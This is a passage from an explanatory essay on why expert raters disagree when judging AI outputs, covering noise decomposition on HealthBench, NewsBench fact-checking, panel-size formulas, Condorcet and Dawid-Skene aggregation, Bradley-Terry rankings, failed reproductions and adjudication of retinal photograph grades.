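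Skew explains only a small part of why these kappas are fairly modest, although the study attributes them to skew rather than disagreement because most of the patches did fix the cause. With a balanced set, the same agreement rates would give kappas of 0.62 and 0.72, still well short of 1. Raters disagreed on 14% to 19% of verdicts even though the question was narrow.

Deciding whether to merge a patch, or add it to a project, involves more than checking that it fixes the bug, because a working patch can still be too hard to maintain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers, the developers who look after a project, review 296 AI-written pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that normally grades code with automated tests (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

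METR also had them review 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these (95% interval about 54% to 80%). If the original merge counts as a first review, this suggests that about a third of acceptances would not be repeated in a second.

This rate is lower than the reversal rate for accepted NeurIPS papers, but the two are hard to compare. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, which means many good papers compete for a place. A merged patch has usually been revised several times until someone was satisfied with it. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, and their standards may have changed since the original merge.

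To allow for this inconsistency, METR divides each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%. This corrects for good patches that maintainers turn down, but not for bad ones they let through. Suppose 30% of a model's patches deserve to be merged, and maintainers accept 68% of those and 10% of the rest. They will accept 27.4% of all its patches, and the model will score about 40%, which is 10 points too high.

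Discussion doesn't always settle whether to merge a code change. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) is a study of reviews in two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. In one Qt review, reviewers debated for five days whether a patch covered enough of the problem and never agreed. A bug report may describe one failure without specifying whether the patch should also prevent similar ones, so reviewers have to decide.

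*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows how much this choice of standard can matter. Three raters judged whether each of 52 AI-written patches was a valid fix for one of five bugs. For every bug, each rater first listed what a valid fix had to do, based on the bug report and a known correct patch. They then each judged all 52 patches twice, once with their own list and once with another rater's.

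| Comparison | Agreement scores |
|---|---|
| Two raters using the same list | 0.53, 0.67, 0.84 |
| One rater using two different lists | 0.35, 0.36, 0.49 |

These scores are probably kappas, since a raw agreement of 35% on a yes-or-no question would be lower than expected from coin tosses. With only three raters and five bugs, the values could easily change in another sample. Still, each rater was less consistent across different lists than any two raters were with each other when using the same list. In this study, verdicts depended more on what a rater thought the patch had to do than on who examined the code.

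## Variance analyses: where expert disagreement comes from

The patch study could trace disagreements to a cause because each rater had written down what a valid fix had to do. Most studies record only verdicts, but researchers can still learn from how those verdicts vary. For example, they can check whether one expert is stricter than the rest on every item, or whether experts change their minds when they see the same work again.

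### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The usual terms for the sources of expert disagreement come from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about why professionals reach different verdicts on the same case. Level noise is a difference in strictness, as when one analyst generally gives lower scores than a colleague. Pattern noise is a difference in how experts react to particular cases. One analyst may mark down reports without a forecast, while another marks down reports without customer profiles. Occasion noise is a difference between one expert's verdicts on the same case at different times, perhaps because she was tired the second time.

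Suppose three analysts each score two reports.

| | Report A | Report B | Analyst's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Analyst 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Analyst 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Report's average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The analysts' averages of 7, 5 and 3 have a variance of 2.67, which measures level noise. If the analysts differed only in strictness, Analyst 1 would score each report two points above that report's average, giving 8 and 6. She gives 9 and 5 instead. Across all three analysts, these deviations have a variance of 0.67, which measures pattern noise. The two variances add up to 3.33, the average variance of the three scores for a report.

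If Analyst 1 read report A again next month and gave it 8, some of that pattern noise would turn out to be occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies these ideas to radiotherapy, therefore treats occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

Bias here is the error that experts share on average. Without an answer key, researchers can measure the noise but not the bias.

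Level noise cancels out when an expert compares two reports, because a strict analyst is strict with both. When experts give scores instead, a single strict rater can lower agreement considerably. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how AI models responded to a user's growing delusions. The strictest and most generous raters usually differ a little, but on one measure one rater averaged 2.47 and the other three averaged 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and the others, and 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three.

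### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of AI responses to health questions. Physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. A case is one response paired with one of 34 criteria.

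The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of the responses, so two physicians voting at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. That makes kappa about 0.38, similar to the figures for research reports and business documents.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts among the physician, the criterion and everything else. The last column of the table divides their remainder further, using a calculation explained below.

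| Source of variation | Reported share | Share with the leftover divided |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | 2% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Left over | 81.8% | |
| Other differences between cases, on which physicians agree | | about 23% |
| Disagreement about particular cases | | about 59% |

The 2.4% is level noise, which is variation that comes from some physicians being stricter overall than others. Few physicians differed much from their colleagues in this way, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

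The 15.8% attributed to the criterion mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others, which can be true even when two physicians agree completely about which responses meet them. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation.

They treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but some of it comes from real differences between responses, because their model has no term for the individual case. A good response that both physicians pass and a bad one that both fail add to this remainder, even though the physicians agree on both.

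The disagreement rate can separate the two. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between physicians on the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, so this variance is 0.11, or about 61% of the total of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 59% for disagreement about particular cases. Strictness still accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement.

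The same calculation puts single-rater reliability at about 0.39, close to the intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians on MedHELM, another medical benchmark. Borgohain and Mariathas call the 0.43 substantially higher than their own 2.4%, but their figure measures differences between physicians, while MedHELM's measures differences between responses.

### Missing information

The questions provide the clearest clue to why experts disagree about particular cases. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

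| Type of prompt | Cases | Disagreement | Odds of disagreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

If a user asks about a drug without giving an age or medical history, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a frail patient with kidney disease. They could then disagree about the response even if they would agree on how to treat either patient.

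Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates the effect. Most cases have only two graders, who either agree or don't, so a large part of the variation would be random even if researchers knew the exact chance of disagreement for every case. If the prompts with missing information had the same disagreement rate as the others, the overall rate in this set would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, a drop of nearly a third.

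It is less certain that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. The comparison does not appear to adjust for the criterion, which explains at least 3.6% of the variation in disagreement across the full dataset, so differences in criteria could account for the whole effect. Responses to prompts with missing information may more often be graded on whether they ask for it, and physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context, more than in any other group.

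The result for genuine medical uncertainty is also limited in scope, because two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that a response acknowledges the evidence is unclear, if that is what the criterion requires. The interval is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement about responses of middling quality than about very good or very bad ones. But they measured quality by the share of physicians who passed a response, so a split vote automatically makes a response look middling. When they measured quality without the labels for the case in question, it explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement instead of 8.3%.

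The data limit the whole analysis in two ways. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so disagreements nearly always had no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 59% was stable pattern noise and how much was occasion noise.

### Strictness about factual claims

Experts disagree about facts too, even when they can look them up. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in journalism, policy and related fields to assess AI answers about politics and current events. The specialists agreed much less on whether a claim was true than on any other question.

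| What the experts decided | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Type of source, from six options | 0.83 |
| Whether the answer was neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a source was state-controlled | 0.69 |
| Which political side a biased answer favoured, if either | 0.65 |
| Whether a claim was true | 0.39 |

The researchers chose about 300 claims for the test set so that 20% were unsupported. If each expert also rejected about a fifth of the claims, an alpha of 0.39 means the experts agreed on about 80% of them.

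The experts also recorded their reasons. According to Wilde and colleagues, most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard rather than about the facts. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amount to "most states". Wilde and colleagues don't say how many disagreements were of this kind.

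This can be consistent with the small role of strictness on HealthBench, because an expert can be strict about one kind of claim and lenient about another. Someone who insists on a full count for "most states" but accepts an approximate date contributes pattern noise. Strictness is level noise only if an expert rejects more claims overall than other experts do, and Wilde and colleagues don't report each expert's rejection rate.

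Some experts probably missed factual errors. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had found a meaningful ambiguity. For example, one claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

### Experts who judge the same item twice

Measuring occasion noise requires a test-retest study, in which experts judge the same items again after some time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this the standard method but notes that it takes a lot of time and money. That may be why so few evaluations of AI work include it.

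The most useful figures come from medicine. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies and reports evidence of occasion noise, in which the same person judges the same case differently at different times, in three of them. In one of the three, by Rutkow and colleagues, surgeons gave opinions on the same written cases at different times, and at least a fifth of the answers changed on 12 of the 19 test cases.

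The review gives these results only as ranges, but their midpoints allow a rough comparison. A surgeon reversed an earlier answer about 23% of the time. If the agreement figures are the share of surgeons who gave the more common answer, two surgeons disagreed about 32% of the time. Occasion noise would then account for about 70% of the disagreement between surgeons. Some reversals may have been genuine changes of opinion, for example after a surgeon learned something new.

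Pathologists are also inconsistent with themselves on borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a category of abnormal cells that is hard to classify, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency, called occasion noise, could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover variance on HealthBench, or roughly 30% to 55% of the disagreement about particular cases. This is a guess, and it may be too high because atypia is much harder to judge than a typical HealthBench case.

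By contrast, stable differences between people seem to have mattered more than occasion noise in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Eight people from a university community rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again, their scores changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Different people's scores correlated at 0.45 to 0.69, and on one pair three people gave 1, 2 and 3. But these raters were not experts, they were judging similarity rather than quality, and they may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

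Kahneman and colleagues tentatively expect occasion noise to be smaller than stable pattern noise in most settings. The similarity ratings fit this expectation but the surgeons' answers don't, so it would be unwise to assume that it holds or that it fails for experts who judge AI reports.

An expert whose second reading differs from the first isn't always being careless, either. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments, labelled what each segment did in the story, and repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels, following much the same sequence of labels but starting one step apart. With only one reader we can't say how common this is, but it looks more like a new interpretation than a lapse of attention.

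### Error or legitimate difference

Researchers disagree about what this variation means. Some hold that a piece of work has a true quality and experts differ because they make mistakes, a view the classical model makes easy to adopt. In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty rejected the idea of a single truth. They argued that people also disagree because the material is ambiguous, the instructions are incomplete, or the people differ. Plank's criticism of treating label variation as noise belongs to the same tradition.

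The two views lead to different predictions.

| | If disagreement is error | If it reflects ambiguity or values |
|---|---|---|
| An expert judges the same work again | The verdict often changes | The verdict usually stays the same |
| An expert learns what a colleague noticed | The verdict changes | The expert accepts the fact but may keep the verdict |
| Someone supplies missing context | Little changes | Disagreement about ambiguous cases falls |
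| Someone asks the experts for their reasons | They cite different facts | They cite different standards or priorities |

The first row is the weakest test because an expert who believes something false will make the same mistake every time, and one who finds two reports equally good may change her choice without being wrong either time.

The surgeons' reversals, the missed claim about Iran's missiles, and the NeurIPS papers with incorrect proofs that only one committee noticed support error as an explanation for disagreement. The HealthBench result on missing context supports ambiguity as an explanation, if the effect is causal. HealthBench also provides slight evidence that differences in values contribute, because physicians disagreed more about criteria with value-laden wording. However, the wording explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement, and agreement among the three AI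 models that classified it was only moderate.

The best evidence for a difference in values comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Despite a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, single-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. It was lowest for "boundaries", or how clearly a response explained the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this criterion, while another averaged 3.8. Of the 170 responses the second rated 4, the first rated 163 a 2.

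Interviews explained the gap. The strict psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. They disagreed about whether a response needed a reminder, though probably not about whether it contained one. In a variance analysis, this disagreement would appear mainly as level noise, although it comes from different standards rather than from one psychiatrist being harder to please.

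Some of the other evidence in the study is weaker than Jafari and colleagues suggest. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which they take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If three raters gave every response 2, 3 and 4 respectively, alpha would be −0.5. They also argue that the strict psychiatrist had a consistent outlook, since this person also rated the responses as more harmful. But they describe 5 both as the best score on every scale and as the most harmful, so it is unclear what the harm ratings mean.

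The interviews took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have worked out their reasons afterwards. They also rated each response only once, so on most criteria some of the disagreement could be occasion noise, where the same person would score the same response differently at another time. There is little room for such noise in the boundaries ratings of a psychiatrist who gave the same score 92% of the time.

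Clinicians don't always disagree this much about mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbot conversations about suicide risk had an inter-rater reliability of about 0.77. They read whole conversations, while the three psychiatrists read single replies and had to guess who would receive them. As one of the psychiatrists said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The studies also used different scales and responses, so the extra context may explain only part of the gap.

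Low agreement alone isn't evidence that experts' values differ. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated conversations on several qualities. Their median reliability was 0.53 for empathy but 0.28 for fluency, which depends much less on a person's values. Reliability may have been low for fluency because the conversations differed so little in it.

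Error and legitimate preference can also affect the same verdict. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* includes two AI explanations of a linear graph that 25 people rated for quality. They gave an average of 3.9 to the explanation whose definition contradicted its example, and 3.2 to a longer one without that mistake. Some raters may reasonably have preferred the simpler explanation, but they probably didn't all notice the contradiction.

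Like the reference answers that Fan and colleagues gave their raters, clearer instructions would probably raise agreement on boundaries, because raters would no longer have to decide for themselves whether a response needs an explicit reminder. The same effect probably contributed to NewsBench's alpha of 0.72 for neutrality. The experts there followed a flowchart in which senior colleagues had already settled many questions of value, and Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with its rules.

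## Expert panels and pairwise preferences as a reference standard

Besides giving clearer instructions, researchers can get a steadier reference standard from experts who disagree by combining verdicts from more of them, or by having them compare outputs instead of scoring them.

### How many experts a panel needs

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of several experts' scores:

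panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of experts and r is single-rater reliability. The formula follows from the classical model, in which averaging k scores divides the error variance by k. For example, if the true scores have a variance of 3 and the errors a variance of 7, r is 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3, and the average of five experts' scores has a reliability of 3 / (3 + 7/5) = 0.68.

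| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The gains from adding experts shrink quickly. In the middle column, the first four extra experts add 0.38, while the last twelve add only 0.11. If each reading took an hour at GDPval's minimum rate of $40, a panel of 21 would cost $840 per document. The three psychiatrists who rated AI responses about mental health had a single-rater reliability of only 0.09 on their worst criterion. At that level, a panel would need 91 psychiatrists to reach 0.9.

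A reliability of 0.9 means that the averages of two such panels, drawn from the same kind of experts, would correlate at 0.9, though both panels could still be wrong.

Large panels are also a poor way to estimate a model's average quality. Suppose a developer can pay for 210 ratings, with the variances above. If 21 experts rate each of 10 reports, the standard error of the model's average score is 0.58 points. If one expert rates each of 210 reports, it is 0.22, because differences between reports average out as well. The ratings still need to come from many experts, since a single strict rater would lower the whole average.

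### Condorcet's jury theorem

For verdicts instead of scores, the classic result is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 21 is right 83% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is less likely to be right.

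Experts who judge the same report rarely meet the independence condition. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent only if the truth itself is the last influence they share. In many expert panels, the last shared influence is evidence that everyone has seen.

Suppose this evidence is the text of a report, and the text points to the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Each expert independently reads the text correctly 80% of the time, so an expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The table compares panels of these experts with panels whose members are also right 74% of the time but make independent errors.

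| Experts | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 89% | 85% |
| 9 | 94% | 88% |
| 21 | 99% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

No panel can be right more than 90% of the time, because a large panel reliably picks the answer the text suggests, and that answer is wrong in one case out of ten. Agreement rates don't reveal this limit. Two experts who share the misleading evidence agree 68% of the time, while two whose errors are independent agree 62% of the time, so the less accurate panel looks more reliable. The limit would rise if the experts had better evidence, for example if one of them checked the report's statistics against their sources.

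*Jury Theorems*, a working paper by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), argues that the theorem's two conditions are in fundamental tension. In the example, we have to consider the misleading reports separately to make the experts' errors independent, but each expert is right only 20% of the time on those reports, so the other condition fails.

### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They developed the method for patient records.

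1. Guess the true label of every item, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gives each label to items of each true kind. Also count how common each true label is.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

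Suppose we estimate in step 2 that Expert 1 is right 90% of the time and Experts 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time, on both acceptable and unacceptable reports. Suppose also that half of all reports are acceptable. Expert 1 accepts a report and the other two reject it. If the report is acceptable, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it isn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the report is acceptable is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, so the method overrules the majority.

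Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the experts' errors are independent once the true label is known. (The documentation for Stan, a program for statistical modelling, writes the whole model as a product of this kind.) If Experts 2 and 3 trained together and always vote alike, they form the majority on every report, so step 2 gives them an error rate of zero. Expert 1, the best on the panel, matches them 58% of the time, so the method puts Expert 1's accuracy at only 58%. Repeating the steps doesn't correct these estimates, because they fit the votes perfectly.

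Small panels also give the method too little information. With two experts and a yes-or-no question, it has to estimate five numbers: two error rates for each expert and the share of items whose true answer is yes. The votes provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible vote combinations must add up to 100%. With three experts, there are seven numbers to estimate and seven independent numbers from the votes, so the model can fit almost any pattern of votes, and researchers can't tell from the votes whether the independence assumption is false.

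The method also assumes that every item has one true label, so an expert who applies a different but reasonable standard will look like one who makes mistakes. Condorcet's theorem has the same limitation. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems as the assumption that an objectively correct option exists.

### A minority of one on the Thai bar exam

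The Thai bar exam shows what can happen when that assumption fails. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners independently score 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. The examiners had the same model answers and official grading rules but did not practise together beforehand. Alpha was 0.36 across all 15 answers and 0.73 when three of them were excluded.

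All three of those answers were about when a company is bound by a director's actions. They reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of law that decided the case, an exception for people who act in good faith. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if the reasoning is good. The rules don't specify how to grade an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits the decisive section.

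| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

On the first answer, all three examiners accepted the conclusion and noticed that the section number was missing. Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable. Examiners B and C thought the candidate had explained the good-faith argument well enough without naming the section. The 6 to 7 point difference matters because the pass mark for the three questions together was 15.

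Neither way of combining the scores preserves this disagreement. The median follows B and C and drops A's reading. The average of 5.3 falls in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, which none of the three chose. Under the Dawid–Skene method, A would seem to be an examiner who tends to mark good answers as unusable. More examiners would make the average more stable, but it would still be a compromise that few of them support.

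Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave the 15 answers to 26 AI judges, and none scored all three disputed answers as A did. They place 22 of the judges in or near the B and C range, but that count includes every judge that averaged at least 5 on the three answers. Only 16 averaged between 6 and 8, and some of the others took a middle position. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that a developer who picks the AI judge that agrees most with a panel will filter out any judge that interprets the rules as A does.

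The study is small. The disputed answers all come from one question, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. We also can't tell whether A's reading is a minority view among all Thai examiners. If 60% of them read the rules as A does, a majority of a random panel of three would still favor the other reading 35% of the time.

### Pairwise preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

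Many evaluations have experts choose the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. Choosing is often easier because experts don't have to decide what separates a 6 from a 7 or remember how they scored earlier outputs.

Pairwise comparison also cancels out differences in strictness. It would have removed most of the gap between the strict and lenient psychiatrists but helped very little on HealthBench, where few physicians were unusually strict or lenient.

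To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a positive number for its strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If systems A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the experts' actual choices most likely. The experts don't have to compare every pair of systems, because results against shared opponents link them.

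A high strength means that experts choose a system often, not that its work is much better. A report identical to its rival except for one corrected typo might win every time. A system could also win 67 comparisons out of 100 by one point each and lose the other 33 by four points each, perhaps because it sometimes invents figures. It would rank first, although its work was on average 0.65 points worse.

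The model also can't represent circular preferences. Suppose three analysts rank a forecast, a set of customer profiles and a short summary.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Forecast | Profiles | Summary |
| Analyst 2 | Profiles | Summary | Forecast |
| Analyst 3 | Summary | Forecast | Profiles |

The forecast beats the profiles, the profiles beat the summary, and the summary beats the forecast, each by two votes to one. Each analyst is consistent, but the panel has no favourite. Bradley–Terry gives all three reports the same strength, so it predicts an even vote on every pair instead of two to one. Someone who sees only the strengths could conclude that the analysts had no clear preferences.

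A forced choice between two bad options still produces a winner. Raters can record this problem if they are allowed to answer "neither", as the physicians in the study by Hosseini and colleagues were. But the standard Bradley–Terry model can't represent that answer, so researchers have to report it separately.

### Stable rankings from unstable verdicts

Experts can produce a reliable ranking of systems even when they hardly agree on individual items. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of preferring system A's report to system B's on any pair. Two experts who see the same pair will then agree only 52% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.04 if the order of the reports is random. But after 101 votes on different pairs, A has a 98% chance of being ahead, and after 1,001 votes it is almost certain to be.

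This is Condorcet's theorem again, but the votes now concern a question with a definite answer, namely which system experts choose more often. If every expert prefers confident writing, that is no longer an error, because the vote measures their preferences. It becomes an error only when someone treats the result as a measure of accuracy.

*Ideation Arena* fits this pattern, with stable rankings despite low agreement on single comparisons. The correlation of 0.98 between the rankings probably overstates their stability a little, because each new ranking used half of the experts from the original one.

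A better test is to repeat the evaluation with new people. ReproHum, a project that repeats human evaluations of language systems, has done this for several studies. *ReproHum #0729-04* (Mille and Lorandi, 2025) found the same order of two summarisation systems as the original study, despite low agreement between raters. With only two systems, this would happen half the time by chance. *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a comparison of three models that write scientific definitions, and found similar relative results but lower scores. Rankings therefore seem to change less than scores when the raters change, but two studies are little evidence.

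### Two reproductions that contradicted each other

Some rankings don't hold up when the evaluation is repeated. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examine three evaluations, each of which other researchers had repeated twice. In each case, one repetition supported the original result and the other contradicted it.

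In one of the original studies, by Feng and colleagues (2021), four raters scored summaries of ten meetings from 1 to 5 for how much key information each summary contained. People wrote one set of summaries, and AI systems produced the other six. The table shows four of the seven sets.

| Source of the summaries | Original | First repetition | Second repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4.60 |
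| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.20 | 2.68 |
| PGN with redundancy detection | 3.15 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| PGN | 2.92 | 2.18 | 1.53 |

Across all seven sources, the second repetition correlated with the original at 0.99 and the first at 0.01. The 0.99 correlation is partly due to the human summaries, which both groups placed far ahead of the AI summaries. Among the six AI systems alone, the correlation is 0.88.

This was not a contradiction between two panels of experts. According to Fresen, Wu-Urbanek and Eger (2024), in *ReproHum#0043*, the raters in the first repetition were four PhD students, all native Chinese speakers with good English, as in the original. One studied natural language processing and three studied sociology and social change. They each received €50 for one to two hours of work. Their kappa was 0.069, compared with 0.48 in the original, so the warning was there before anyone compared the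 rankings. (Fresen and colleagues give a correlation of 0.481 with the original, but this matches a calculation from each system's most common score, not its average.)

Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error matched scores to the wrong summaries. But if the same mix-up had affected all four raters, their scores would still have agreed with one another. The low kappa therefore suggests either that each rater's scores were mixed up differently or that the raters really did disagree, perhaps because the meeting transcripts were long and hard to follow.

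Huidrom and Belz had nine groups of AI models score the same summaries to decide which repetition to believe. All nine groups agreed with the original, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. This confirms that the human summaries were better, and all nine groups also ranked HMNet first among the systems. The scores are much weaker evidence for how the other systems rank, because the correlations fall to between about 0.2 and 0.6 without the human summaries.

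In another of the three cases, raters compared summaries of basketball games. Raters in the original study and one repetition ranked a simple template system last for coherence, but raters in the other repetition ranked it first. Huidrom and Belz suggest that a bug may have reversed the signs of the scores. But a simple reversal doesn't fit the results well, because undoing it would put first a system that the original raters ranked second to last. The raters could also have ranked the template system first because they thought its fixed order was good organisation.

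### Claims that a panel or a preference count can support

Whether a panel is a sound standard depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Is a panel or preference count a sound standard? |
|---|---|
| Experts of this kind usually prefer system A to system B | Yes, with many different items and experts, and ideally a repetition with new raters |
| This report is better than that one | Only if the panel is large enough and the vote isn't close |
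| This system's work is good enough to use | A panel can judge this if asked directly, but a preference count can't show it |
| The statements in this report are true | No, unless the experts have checked them against sources |
| This answer deserves 7 points under these rules | Only where the rules settle how to grade it |

For the first claim, the researcher also has to say who the experts are, because engineers may not share the preferences of sociology students. For the other claims, it helps to publish every vote so readers can see which verdicts were close.

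## Discussion, adjudication and rubrics as a reference standard

Publishing every vote shows readers which verdicts were close, but researchers who need one label per item still have to settle those verdicts. Adjudication settles them through discussion or a senior expert's ruling. A rubric is meant to prevent experts from disagreeing in the first place by specifying what they should look for. Both usually raise agreement, but don't necessarily make the labels more accurate.

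Suppose a report contains a fatal flaw, and each of three experts has a 75% chance of noticing it, independently of the others.

| How the panel decides | Chance of catching the flaw | Final agreement between two members |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without discussion | 84% | 63% |
| Discussion in which everyone adopts the senior member's verdict | 75% | 100% |
| Discussion in which anyone who saw the flaw can convince the others | 98% | 100% |

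The last two panels look equally good to someone who sees only the final labels. Discussion improves accuracy in the third panel because an expert can point to something the others can check.

### Retina specialists who discussed disputed photographs

Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded photographs of patients' eyes. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

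The discussion mainly changed the grades of photographs that showed disease. Of the 125 photographs that the consensus graded as mild, the majority vote from before the discussion had called 58 healthy. Of the 210 with moderate or worse disease, the majority had missed 25, or 12%. Across all 1,813 photographs, the consensus and the majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91, but 1,478 of the photographs showed healthy eyes, and the two methods nearly always matched on those.

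These count as misses only if the consensus was right, and the study had no independent test of that. The reasons for disagreement suggest it usually was right. Three ophthalmologists who were not on the panel also graded the photographs, and their majority vote differed from the consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed those cases and attributed 36% to overlooked microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20% to artefacts such as dust on the lens, both of which an expert can point out to a colleague.

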